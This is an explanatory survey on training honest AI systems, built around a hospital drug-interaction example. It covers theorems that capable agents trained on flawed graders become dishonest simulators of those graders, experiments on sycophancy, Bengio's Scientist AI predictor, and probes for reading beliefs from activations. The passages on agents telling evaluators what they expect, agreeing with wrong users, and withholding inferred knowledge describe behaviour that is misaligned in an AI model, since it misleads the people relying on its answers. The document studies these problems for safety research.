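Friedl and colleagues prove that the two coincide under two conditions. First, the agent's observations must settle the question, so that P\* gives one value probability 1 whatever the agent observes. Second, the agent must be capable enough, as measured by its regret, which is the expected reward it loses compared with the best possible policy.

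1. Suppose the agent's regret stays below δ however the environment changes. By an earlier theorem of Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, the agent's probability for each variable, given its direct causes, is then wrong by at most a constant times δ.
2. The probability of Y given the observations depends on finitely many of these numbers, so its error is at most Cδ for some constant C.
3. P\* gives the true value of Y probability 1, so Pᴬ gives it at least 1 − Cδ.
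4. Once Cδ is below 1/2, the true value is the agent's best guess. The honest answer is then the true one.

The question of whether metronidazole interacts with alcohol may not meet the first condition, because the published evidence may not settle it. The theorem also requires that the answer not influence the facts that determine the reward. This excludes the case of a patient who drinks if and only if the system reports a low probability.

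Rewarding true answers encourages honesty even when the observations don't show which answer is true. An agent that gets a reward of 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one maximises its expected reward by giving the answer it thinks most probable. But the hospital can give this reward only if its graders know which answers are true.

### Mistakes that an agent can learn

Friedl and colleagues add a variable E for the answer that the evaluator considers correct. The reward is 1 if the agent's answer D equals E, and 0 otherwise. They call an agent that always gives the evaluator's answer an evaluation simulator. This generalises the human simulator, since the evaluator could be a committee or a program.

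The evaluator makes a "learnable mistake" if, given what the agent observes in some training situation, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. The first negative result is that if the evaluator makes such a mistake, every robustly capable agent is a dishonest evaluation simulator.

Suppose an agent has read the trials and gives a probability of 0.7 that metronidazole doesn't interact with alcohol. It has also learned that the pharmacists who grade it will follow the label, which says the two interact, with probability 0.95. Its expected reward is 0.95 for "interacts" and 0.05 for "does not interact", so it maximizes its expected reward by saying "interacts".

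Random errors do less harm. If the pharmacists knew the truth but pressed the wrong key 10% of the time, "does not interact" would earn 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the honest answer would still earn more.

An agent that trusted labels as much as the pharmacists do would also say "interacts", and it would be honest. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that a robustly capable agent has accurate models of both drugs and its graders. A real system trained on the pharmacists' grades might not have both.

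### Flawless feedback

The second negative result assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations. Friedl and colleagues illustrate it with an AI that learns from a human engineer's labels to say whether code is correct. The table gives invented examples from a hospital's software.

| Code | Stage | Engineer's verdict | Honest policy | Evaluation simulator |
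|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts milligrams to grams by dividing by 1,000 | Training | correct | correct | correct |
| Converts milligrams to grams by dividing by 100 | Training | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Averages a list of doses but crashes if the list is empty | Training | incorrect | incorrect | incorrect |
| Adds two numbers and halves the sum, which can be too large for the computer to store | After training | correct | incorrect | correct |

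The engineer is right about the first three pieces of code and misses the bug in the last. Both policies get full marks in training.

The proof generalises this by comparing two rewards, one for giving the most probable true answer and one for matching the evaluator. In training, the same policies are best for both. An agent that always pursues the second reward is therefore fully capable on the training data, and a training method that might produce any agent with that capability might produce this one. On the last piece of code, the agent still predicts the engineer's verdict perfectly, but the intended goal was to give the most probable true answer. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

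A million more examples like the first three would still give the policies equal scores. The last example would give them different scores, but only if someone labelled it correctly. The hospital could hire a better engineer or run more tests, but the system could then learn to simulate the improved evaluation, which would have its own blind spots. Christiano and colleagues consider a series of richer training sets and argue that none solves the problem.

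The theorem doesn't show how likely the simulator is. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they would reject any method that could produce the simulator. A hospital might accept a small risk, but it would need evidence that the risk was small, and good scores on the training questions can't provide that.

### Which premise to deny

The second theorem assumes that training is "indifferent" between capable agents, meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any of them. Since some of those agents are dishonest, the conclusion follows almost immediately. The theorem therefore mainly shows that honest training requires some reason for training to favour the honest agent, rather than that honest training is impossible.

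One argument against indifference is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions, and reporting one's own beliefs may be simpler than modelling someone else's errors. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors. Christiano and colleagues consider several ways of penalising the human simulator during training and argue that these are insufficient too.

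Harris and colleagues instead label each training example with how good its evaluator was, and after training they ask the model to answer for an ideal evaluator. In one experiment, a model with 7 billion parameters had to say whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was right. When the user was wrong, the model received a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s varied between 0.5 and 1.5. The label gave the value of s, so the model could learn that agreement earned a higher reward only from suggestible evaluators. After training, they gave the model a label describing an evaluator who gave no reward for false agreement.

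The model then accepted 21.6% of wrong answers on average, compared with 47.9% after training without labels and 47.6% with shuffled labels. That 21.6% average combines six training runs that worked well with three that stayed sycophantic. In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained a model on politically slanted articles. Labels raised its even-handedness from 49.8% to 64.8%, but it had scored 82.0% before any of this training.

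These results show that labels can change what a model learns from bad feedback. But the researchers could write accurate labels because they had set the evaluator's flaws themselves. For values of s below 1, correcting the user already earned more reward than agreeing, so the model also had examples that favored the truth. A hospital that doesn't know where its pharmacists are wrong could supply neither the labels nor the examples. It would also have to check that what the model treated as an ideal evaluator was someone who knew the truth, not just a stricter pharmacist.

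Other approaches deny other premises:

- **The evaluator will make mistakes after training.** The vault's owners could install more cameras, and the hospital could ask only questions that its pharmacists can check. Christiano and colleagues recommend independent sensors but doubt that they would stop a sufficiently sophisticated plan. Asking only checkable questions gives up the knowledge that the hospital wanted.
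- **Training depends only on behaviour.** A designer could use the network's internal activations as well, since *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* reports that probes can often recover a right answer when the model gives a wrong one.
- **The reward is agreement with an evaluator.** Bengio and colleagues' proposed predictor, a version of what they call Scientist AI, instead learns from data that separate claims from facts, although Friedl and colleagues think that their results apply to such systems too.

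Friedl and colleagues also assume that the trainers and the agent use the same variables. Without this assumption, the problem is harder. In one of Christiano and colleagues' examples, the AI's model records what is at each point in space, while the owners think of their diamond as "in the vault" or "in a robber's pack". Translating between the two is easy because a program can look up where the diamond is. But if the hospital's system predicted reactions from chemical patterns that no pharmacist had a concept for, it would be unclear what would count as an honest answer to "Does this drug interact with alcohol?"

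### Who decides which statements are false

If many companies offer such systems, the evaluator may be a regulator or a certification body. *Truthful AI* proposes a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as such. Certifiers would test systems before release, and adjudicators would rule on disputed statements afterwards. Neither would need to inspect a system's beliefs, which is one reason the paper proposes a standard of truthfulness rather than honesty.

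The evaluators would still need to understand each subject at least as well as the systems they judged. If they penalised claims they couldn't verify, users would lose the benefit of a system's better understanding, but if they accepted those claims, the system could lie freely. By Friedl and colleagues' first theorem, training a capable system to pass such tests would produce one that said what the evaluators believed wherever their errors were predictable. *Truthful AI* suggests using already trusted AI systems to help judge the others.

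It also warns that political interests could capture the evaluators and turn them into something like Orwell's Ministry of Truth. One safeguard is to let systems state almost any view if they add suitable caveats. The hospital's system could then say that it doubts the metronidazole warning, as long as it added that the label supports the warning. The proposal also recommends that adjudicators revise their rulings on new evidence instead of relying on precedent. Having several evaluating bodies would make it harder for one group to control all the rulings, but would make it more likely that some group captures at least one body. Decentralised systems such as Wikipedia or prediction markets are a possible alternative.

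In July 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, proposed a *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would apply the existing ban on deceptive business practices to AI accuracy. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the statement holds that consumers reasonably expect AI systems to aim at truthful and accurate outputs, and that a company is likely to deceive them if it steers outputs towards other goals without adequate disclaimers. Because this rule concerns what companies disclose, the FTC could sometimes apply it without deciding whether a particular output was true.

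In its proposal, the FTC singles out a harder case, Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which it says appears to coerce companies into altering outputs to serve the state's ideological objectives. According to another law firm, Frankfurt Kurnit, the FTC argues that the act could make a company suppress a correct result to avoid unequal outcomes for protected groups. To enforce the policy on that basis, the FTC would have to decide which result was correct.

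In a comment on the proposal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC "an arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", and that the disclaimers would make this worse (EFF, 2026). Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, urge the agency to withdraw the policy and focus on protecting consumers.

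## Training a predictor to separate facts from claims

If the hospital rewards a system for matching its pharmacists' verdicts, a capable system may learn to predict what the pharmacists will say. LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has proposed a system called Scientist AI that would not use that reward. It would learn from a record of who said what, work out which facts best explain that record, and answer questions about the facts. Bengio and colleagues make the formal case for its central component, the Predictor, a neural network that takes a statement y and a context x and returns a probability for y given x.

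### Recording claims as claims

The first stage, contextualization, rewrites every source as statements that are true as recorded. A factual observation states a measured value, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proved theorem. A communication act states that a particular source said something, and includes the venue and date.

Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society, which claims in its list of frequently asked questions that the Earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². The dataset correctly records that the society stated this in 2025, but that record leaves open whether the Earth does accelerate upward. The Predictor should give the society's claim a negligible probability because it conflicts with most of the other data.

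The hospital's sources might become the following records:

| Source | Record | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Metronidazole label | The manufacturer warned against alcohol on this date. | communication act |
| Conclusion of a trial report | The researchers wrote that they found no interaction. | communication act |
| Blood test from the trial | The acetaldehyde reading had this value. | factual observation |
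| Dose calculator | The program printed 250 for this input. | factual observation |
| Greeting on a patient forum | A user wrote "Hello!" | communication act |

"Hello!" is neither true nor false, but it is true that someone wrote it. Contested moral claims are recorded the same way, so the designer doesn't have to decide whether they have truth values.

Bengio and colleagues specify what contextualization must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm. Their rule is to treat a source as a communication act unless it is clearly a measurement, computation or proof. This rule can be hard to apply, even to "The Earth orbits the Sun", their own example of a verified fact in factual syntax. That statement is a conclusion from many measurements, and elsewhere they classify communicated scientific theories as communication acts.

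### Inferring the facts behind the claims

When a record states that someone claimed x, training must also include a hidden variable for whether x is true. A second learned component, the Explainer, proposes this variable and others that might account for the claim, such as the speaker's motives. The Predictor assigns probabilities to them all. If many people say that the Earth is flat, one possible explanation is that it is flat. Another, which fits the rest of the data better, is that they belong to a group with a shared false belief.

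The target of training is the Bayesian posterior. It starts from a prior, P₀, over causal models, which are programs that specify how each variable depends on others. The prior favours short programs. After n records, which together form the dataset Dₙ, the posterior is

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

In this example with invented numbers, the prior probability that metronidazole interacts with alcohol is 1/2. Manufacturers warn about 95% of drugs that interact and, out of caution, 80% of drugs that don't. One warning multiplies the odds of an interaction by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. A trial with no reactions is nine times as probable if there is no interaction as if there is one, so it divides the odds by 9. The posterior probability of an interaction is then about 0.12.

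Nineteen more labels don't change the probability if, in the causal model, their publishers copied the first, but it becomes 0.78 if the model treats all twenty labels as independent. Besides having a hidden variable for truth, the Predictor must therefore learn how claims spread. It must also learn how often manufacturers warn unnecessarily, which requires evidence about other drugs.

In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They argue that an ordinary language model would come to repeat the claim, while a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people who make it. When 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, interviewed Bengio, the host objected that current models already mostly reject conspiracy theories. Bengio agreed, but replied that models do absorb errors and prejudices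 that most people share.

The two kinds of syntax also let a doctor ask "Would a pharmacist say that metronidazole interacts with alcohol?" and, separately, "Does it interact?" A system that simulates people gives the same answer to both. Bengio and colleagues require a training objective that is 0 when the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. Such an objective wouldn't reward the Predictor for agreeing with a pharmacist. They don't give a formula for the objective, and no computer could calculate the posterior exactly for a dataset of this size, so any real Predictor will only approximate the posterior.

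### Statements about the predictor's own outputs

The Predictor's answers can affect the world, so the system needs statements about those answers. Bengio and colleagues add them level by level.

1. Level 0 contains basic statements, such as "Metronidazole interacts with alcohol."
2. The designer combines the statements of a level using "not" and "and".
3. For any two of the resulting statements, x and y, the next level adds statements about the probability that the system releases for y given x. Each gives one binary digit of that probability.
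4. The process repeats without end, and the full language contains every level.

For example, 0.4 begins 0.011 in binary. Level 1 includes "The first digit of the released probability for a metronidazole interaction is 0", which means the probability is below 1/2. Level 2 includes statements about the probability the system assigns to that Level 1 statement.

As with typed truth, a statement can refer only to what earlier levels contain, so the construction can't produce a statement equivalent to "my own released probability is below 1/2". Unlike a Tarskian hierarchy, it doesn't need a new truth predicate at each level, because the added statements describe numbers the system releases.

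However, Bengio and colleagues also use statements about the posterior, such as "the posterior probability of an interaction is below 1/2", which they treat as determinate mathematical claims without assigning them levels. Level 0 also contains English and mathematics, so the paradoxical sentences would return if a sentence there could describe its own posterior probability. The designer has to exclude such sentences by counting only statements with a determinate truth value as valid. The same restriction must apply to hidden variables. The record "A curator wrote that entry 4071 is not true" is harmless, but if the curator's sentence is itself entry 4071, there is no fact for the corresponding hidden variable to represent.

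Levels also don't remove loops in which a report affects the outcome it predicts. For example, a patient on disulfiram might drink if and only if the system reports a probability of drinking below 1/2. Bengio and colleagues handle these loops by treating a released answer as an intervention. The Predictor can correctly predict what the patient would do after each possible report. Separate software, called the scaffold, then looks for a number that would still be right after its release. No such number exists for this patient, so the scaffold may choose 1/2, which gives the smallest error. If several numbers would each become correct once released, as with a trusted election forecast, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit rules that people can audit.

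### Epistemic caution

Bengio and colleagues define epistemic caution using a tolerance, ρ. The Predictor fails on a query if it reports a probability above 1 − ρ/2 when the posterior is below 1 − ρ, or below ρ/2 when the posterior is above ρ. With ρ = 0.1, it fails if it reports more than 0.95 when the posterior is below 0.9, or less than 0.05 when the posterior is above 0.1. This definition penalizes confident mistakes but not vague answers, which a doctor, for example, may tolerate more easily.

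| Predictor | Posterior | Failure of caution? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.85 | yes |
| 0.97 | 0.92 | no |
| 0.94 | 0.30 | no |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | yes |

The third row is the largest error in the table, but it doesn't count because 0.94 falls just short of the threshold for confidence.

A Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every tolerance ρ, the share of queries on which it fails approaches 0 as training continues. With ρ = 0.1, every failure involves a gap of more than 0.05 between the Predictor and the posterior. Bengio and colleagues assume that, with enough training, gaps of any fixed size become vanishingly rare among the queries that users ask, so failures do too. The difficult part of the argument is the assumption that training converges this way. Even if it does, the Predictor may be overconfident on unusual questions.

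Caution is also defined relative to the posterior, not the facts. If misleading records give a false statement a posterior probability of 0.99, a Predictor that reports 0.99 is cautious and honest in Bengio and colleagues' sense.

Most questions about patients can't be answered with certainty in advance, but questions about the posterior probabilities of the possible answers can. If the hospital knows that the Predictor's output is within 0.02 of the posterior, then an output of 0.40 for a reaction means that the posterior is between 0.38 and 0.42. The hospital can use such intervals to decide whether a risk is below its limit, provided it can establish the 0.02 bound.

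### Consequence invariance and the safety bound

An accurate predictor could still be dangerous if training gave it a reason to influence events. A system that the hospital rewarded for successful forecasts might learn to make patients more predictable. Bengio and colleagues therefore require consequence invariance, which means that training must not favour a Predictor because of what happens, or what anyone expects to happen, when people act on its answers. The hospital may train on past patients' outcomes, and it may add the outcomes of the Predictor's own advice to a later dataset as ordinary observations. But it may not choose between two Predictors by checking which one's advice led to better results.

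The formal version uses symmetry. If a rearrangement of possible futures leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, training must treat a Predictor and its rearranged counterpart alike. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior itself has this symmetry. They illustrate it with a number that moves one step left or right at random, with odds that the Predictor's forecasts can change. A Predictor with the symmetry can't steer the number to +5 from every starting point, because it would have to push the number equally strongly towards −5 from the mirror-image positions. But it could hold the number at 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues concede that the symmetry is hard to test from a system's behaviour, and that its exact relation to the informal rule needs more work.

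The safety argument also includes a guardrail, which withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of some harm H by more than a threshold, compared with giving no answer. The Predictor estimates this increase before the scaffold releases the answer. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so raising the risk of H from 1% to 2% increases the log-odds by about 0.70, and a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer. A Predictor is "dangerous" if, despite the guardrail, its answers together raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit the designers chose.

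The bound is

probability that training yields a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues define R and C by grouping possible Predictors into bands with similar training losses, so those in a band are about equally far from the posterior. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is a limit on how many times larger training can make the dangerous share of any band. If R were 10⁻¹² and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor would be at most 10⁻⁹.

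The proof considers each band separately. The dangerous share in a band starts at R or less, and training multiplies it by at most C, so it never exceeds C × R. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed C × R either. This bound gives no protection unless C × R is well below 1, which Bengio and colleagues argue for but don't prove.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if it misjudges 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors in a band made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, only a fraction 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ of them would make all 10,000. Bengio and colleagues call the figure illustrative, and their theorem doesn't assume independence, but the intuition needs something close to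 it. A network that had failed to learn that one style of flattery harms people could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. They acknowledge that the rarity argument can fail if harmful errors coincide with common ways for a network to be wrong.

They argue that C is small because consequence invariance removes any signal pointing training towards dangerous Predictors, leaving only accidental correlation. They suggest checking, among Predictors with equal loss, whether the information that guides training also predicts which ones are dangerous. For R, they propose training many networks and searching each band for dangerous examples. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none wouldn't establish it. R is especially hard to measure in the low-loss bands where training should end, because random networks almost never land there.

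LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, or agents that other people build around the Predictor. It also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm. If nothing in the data suggests that a drug combination is lethal, a Predictor that recommends it may not count as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore separately assume that the posterior, with its guardrail, would be safe enough.

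### Where the design presupposes truth

The formal model assumes that every recorded observation is true, so the posterior gives each factual record a probability of 1 regardless of the other data. If a clerk entered "Metronidazole interacts with alcohol" in factual syntax, no later trial could lower its probability. Bengio and colleagues treat data as communication acts by default to make such errors rare, and recommend data-quality checks and more abstention where errors remain possible. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Bengio expected a small percentage of errors to make little difference. Programs and machine-checked proofs provide plenty of uncontested facts. Scientific measurements could have their own syntax, since instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat.

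Bengio also explained there that the main purpose of verified facts is to teach the system what factual syntax means. The hospital therefore wouldn't need verified answers about drugs. The Predictor would learn from theorems and program outputs how to state that something is so, and would then use the same form for statements about metronidazole. This is an advantage over training on pharmacists' verdicts, but the design then depends on how well that form carries over to subjects with few verified facts.

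A second assumption, realizability, is that the prior covers at least one correct causal model. Bengio and colleagues argue that their models can use natural language, mathematics and programs of any length, which can express every known scientific theory. They support this with the Church–Turing thesis, according to which a program can carry out any step-by-step calculation. The thesis doesn't establish that the world follows a computable model. Even if it does, training on finite data may never find the right one. They offer no direct test of realizability.

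*Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post about an earlier version of the proposal, makes the related argument that nobody can deduce the correct causal model from observations without either acting on the world or making causal assumptions. For example, hospital records might show that patients with a warning on their chart have more reactions to alcohol. The warning might cause anxiety that produces symptoms, or doctors might warn the patients who were already most at risk. A commenter replied that useful causal assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes usually precede effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. Another reply objected that such a system would index human knowledge instead of doing science.

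The 2026 design restricts causal models to those that respect the order of events, and the Predictor can learn from records of other people's experiments. That meets the objection for drugs tested in randomised trials. For other drugs, the Predictor should remain uncertain, and Bengio and colleagues admit that their data can't distinguish between some causal models.

The design also assumes that the explanations will rely mainly on factual variables. Bengio and colleagues argue that they will because facts cause beliefs, and beliefs cause claims. If a compound has some property, that one fact can explain what chemists, manufacturers and patients say about it in many contexts. An explanation using only claims would have to account for each context separately.

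This works well when the speakers have had contact with the fact. But when a society shares a mistake, one false "fact" can explain its claims just as compactly. A Predictor trained only on 16th-century medical writing might use "Leeches cure fever" as a compact explanation of why so many physicians recommended leeches. Measurements could expose the error, as could evidence that the physicians had all read the same authorities, but the compactness of the explanation alone would not. Bengio and colleagues propose inspecting the Explainer's suggestions and comparing the Predictor's answers about a claim in factual syntax with its answers about who would assert it.

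Finally, factual syntax must keep its intended meaning. The variable labelled "x is true" might come to represent "a careful expert would say x". Bengio and colleagues defend against this with semantic anchoring. The same words name the hidden fact and the content of the claims about it, and the variable has to fit with paraphrases, translations, measurements, and whatever x implies or contradicts. A variable with some other meaning would usually explain this evidence less well and need a longer description.

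The proposed tests would change one feature of a question at a time, such as its wording, its language, or whether it uses factual or communication syntax. They would also check that the answers respect contradictions and implications, and try factual syntax on subjects where the training data contained mostly claims.

These tests would catch a variable whose meaning changed from one sentence to the next. They would be worse at catching a predictor that consistently simulates experts, because careful experts also accept paraphrases and avoid contradictions. As with Friedl and colleagues' evaluation simulators, it could be exposed only in cases where the experts are wrong and someone knows the right answer. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, conceded that the meaning of hidden variables might drift, and suggested checking it against the meaning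 an ordinary language model would give. But such a model learned from what people say, so the check could miss a drift from what is true toward what people say.

### Experiments so far

None of the papers on LawZero's research page presents a trained Predictor. The experimental paper there tests whether existing language models can detect artificial disturbances in their own internal activity, which doesn't show whether contextualization makes a model honest. Fornasiere and colleagues say the system is being built. Treating released answers as interventions requires the Predictor to correctly answer questions about what would happen if it gave a different answer, and they call ensuring this an open problem.

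Bengio told 80,000 Hours about two planned kinds of experiment. One would train small models, with fewer than 10 billion weights, from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. The other would continue training a large existing model on contextualized data. That is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees wouldn't apply, because they assume a network that starts from random weights. The researchers would check whether deception falls as this training continues, and whether ability falls with it.

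Most of the openly available models they tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little further training on any data. Bengio suspects that the models' original training had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A drop in scores after Scientist AI training therefore wouldn't show that the method had made a model less capable.

### Knowledge that the predictor may not report

Bengio and colleagues state that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Because the hidden variables are English sentences, users can ask about them directly, and people can inspect the reasoning in the Explainer's suggestions. But the network may also encode beliefs that no sentence in its language expresses. Bengio and colleagues argue that their safety case can tolerate this because, to cause serious harm, a hidden goal would have to either appear in the explanations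 or distort many estimates of harm in a coordinated way. The safety bound is meant to make such coordinated distortion improbable.

The hospital would still lose any information the network withheld. In the 2025 talk, Bengio said that such a system might withhold things it knows, but that people could trust its confident answers once it had enough data and computing power. Suppose the network has inferred from the chemistry that metronidazole is harmless with alcohol, but answers 0.4 when a doctor asks. A test for failures of epistemic caution with a tolerance of 0.1 would not reveal that the network had withheld this conclusion, because 0.4 is too far from 0 and 1 to count as a failure.

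## Reading beliefs from a network's activations

If the hospital's network has computed that metronidazole is harmless with alcohol but still outputs 0.4, the designer can try to find that conclusion inside the network. A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates them in a series of steps called layers. A probe is a small classifier that estimates some property of the text, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations alone.

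### How to train a probe

The designer collects statements labelled true or false, runs each one through the model, and saves the activations at one layer. Most researchers use the last token, because its activations can draw on everything before it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a standard recipe. They subtract the average activation from each statement's activations, which leaves a list of numbers h. The probe has a list of weights, w, with one weight for each number in h, and estimates the probability that the statement is true as

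p = σ(w · h), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts w until p is near 1 for the statements labelled true and near 0 for the others.

Suppose a model had only two activations per token instead of several thousand, and training produced w = (2, −1). If "Disulfiram interacts with alcohol" gives h = (1, 0.5), the weighted sum is 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and p is about 0.82. If "Amoxicillin interacts with alcohol" gives h = (−1, 0.5), the sum is −2.5 and p is about 0.08. We can picture w as an arrow in the space of possible activations. Researchers call it a truth direction because moving a statement's activations along it raises p.

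Training rewards the probe only for matching the labels, but the hospital needs a probe trained on disulfiram and warfarin to work on metronidazole too. The hospital therefore hopes that the model marks all the statements it treats as true in the same way.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what conditions a language model's internal state must meet to count as a belief. An experimenter can measure a person's beliefs by offering bets or paying for forecasts under a proper scoring rule. A language model can't collect the payment, and nobody knows whether it would care about money, but researchers can inspect and change every one of its activations. Some critics object that a model trained to predict the next word can't have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that evolution selected people for reproduction,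 and people still track the truth in some areas because doing so is useful. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether the same has happened in language models.

Their accuracy standard requires the probe's readings to be mostly true on questions the model should be able to answer. A tester can check this only with settled facts, so the test could include disulfiram but not metronidazole. But on settled facts, truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists, and a probe that had learned one of those would get the same score. Pharmacists' approval could be another such property, as it was for the evaluation simulators that Friedl and colleagues describe.

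Coherence requires the readings to follow the rules of logic and probability and to stay the same when a claim is reworded. A tester can check this without an answer key. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. The reading for "Disulfiram interacts with alcohol and warfarin interacts with alcohol" shouldn't change if we swap the two halves.

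Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. One might train a probe on statements about cities, for example, and test it on statements about drugs. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement pragmatic. A model could represent truth differently for each subject, but then a probe trained on labeled subjects would be no help on unlabeled ones.

Finally, the model must use the state as one would use a belief. To test this, researchers change the activations and see what the model does. In one illustration by Herrmann and Levinstein, someone is leaving the house in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If pushing the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes the model recommend the newspaper, this is evidence that it was using that state. A general test is harder to design because what a system does depends on its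 goals as well as its beliefs, and even a liar benefits from having true beliefs.

All four standards come in degrees, and none is enough by itself. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone, on sentences such as "Penguins can fly". Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the probes had not learned truth, by testing them on negated sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when they trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

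### Finding truth from axioms alone

Since labels can mislead a probe, we might try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to identify truth by its logical behaviour. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts:

- "Does metronidazole interact with alcohol? Yes"
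- "Does metronidazole interact with alcohol? No"

The program computes the model's activations for both texts. It then subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. The probe gives the two texts the scores p⁺ and p⁻. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

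The first term is 0 when the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small when at least one score is near 0, which discourages the probe from giving everything a score of 0.5. Both terms can be computed without knowing whether the statement is true.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
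| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answers about metronidazole in the last two rows are opposite, yet both rows have a perfect score. This is the flipping symmetry of truth discovery again. In their tests, Burns and colleagues used the more accurate of the two labellings, which requires an answer key. They also proposed a way to choose without one. If a statement and its negation fall into different groups, the group that contains their conjunction is the false one, because the conjunction must be false.

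CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the same models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained on labels. These averages cover five models and leave out a sixth that had trained on most of the datasets. In another test, Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before each question. This hardly affected any model but one, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The gap suggests that the model had information about the correct answers that it didn't use in its own, but the odd format may have caused the drop, since a list of correct answers had a similar effect.

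### Why the axioms don't single out truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any way of answering the questions can achieve a CCS loss of 0. Let h be any rule that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, and set p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The two scores add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so the loss is 0. For example, h could be 1 when a drug's label warns against alcohol and 0 otherwise. Metronidazole's label has this warning, so "Yes" scores 1 and "No" scores 0, whatever the drug does in the body. The loss would also be 0 if h depended only on whether the drug's name has an even number of letters.

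A second theorem covers probes with scores between 0 and 1. It needs a small correction to the loss, because the original isn't symmetric. Scores of 0.8 and 0.3 give a loss of 0.10, but the reversed scores, 0.2 and 0.7, give a loss of only 0.05. Farquhar and colleagues replace the confidence term with the square of the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which makes the loss 0.05 for both pairs. With this correction, reversing any probe's scores on any set of questions leaves the loss unchanged. A probe that was right about every drug would therefore have the same loss as one that was wrong only about metronidazole.

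The theorems don't show that a linear probe could express every such rule or that training would find it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mostly on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. In one, which involved classifying film reviews as positive or negative, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text pair. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the CCS probes had learned to perfectly separate the pairs ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed".

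In a more realistic version, the text described Alice as an expert on reviews and gave her randomly chosen opinion. The probes predicted Alice's opinion regardless of what the review said. In a model further trained to follow instructions, this happened only when the text repeated the opinion several times. In a third experiment, the text explained that Alice dislikes capitalism and gives wrong answers about companies. Nearly half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. Farquhar and colleagues caution that the probes may not represent Alice's beliefs as such. In the second experiment, the probes might only have detected whether "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

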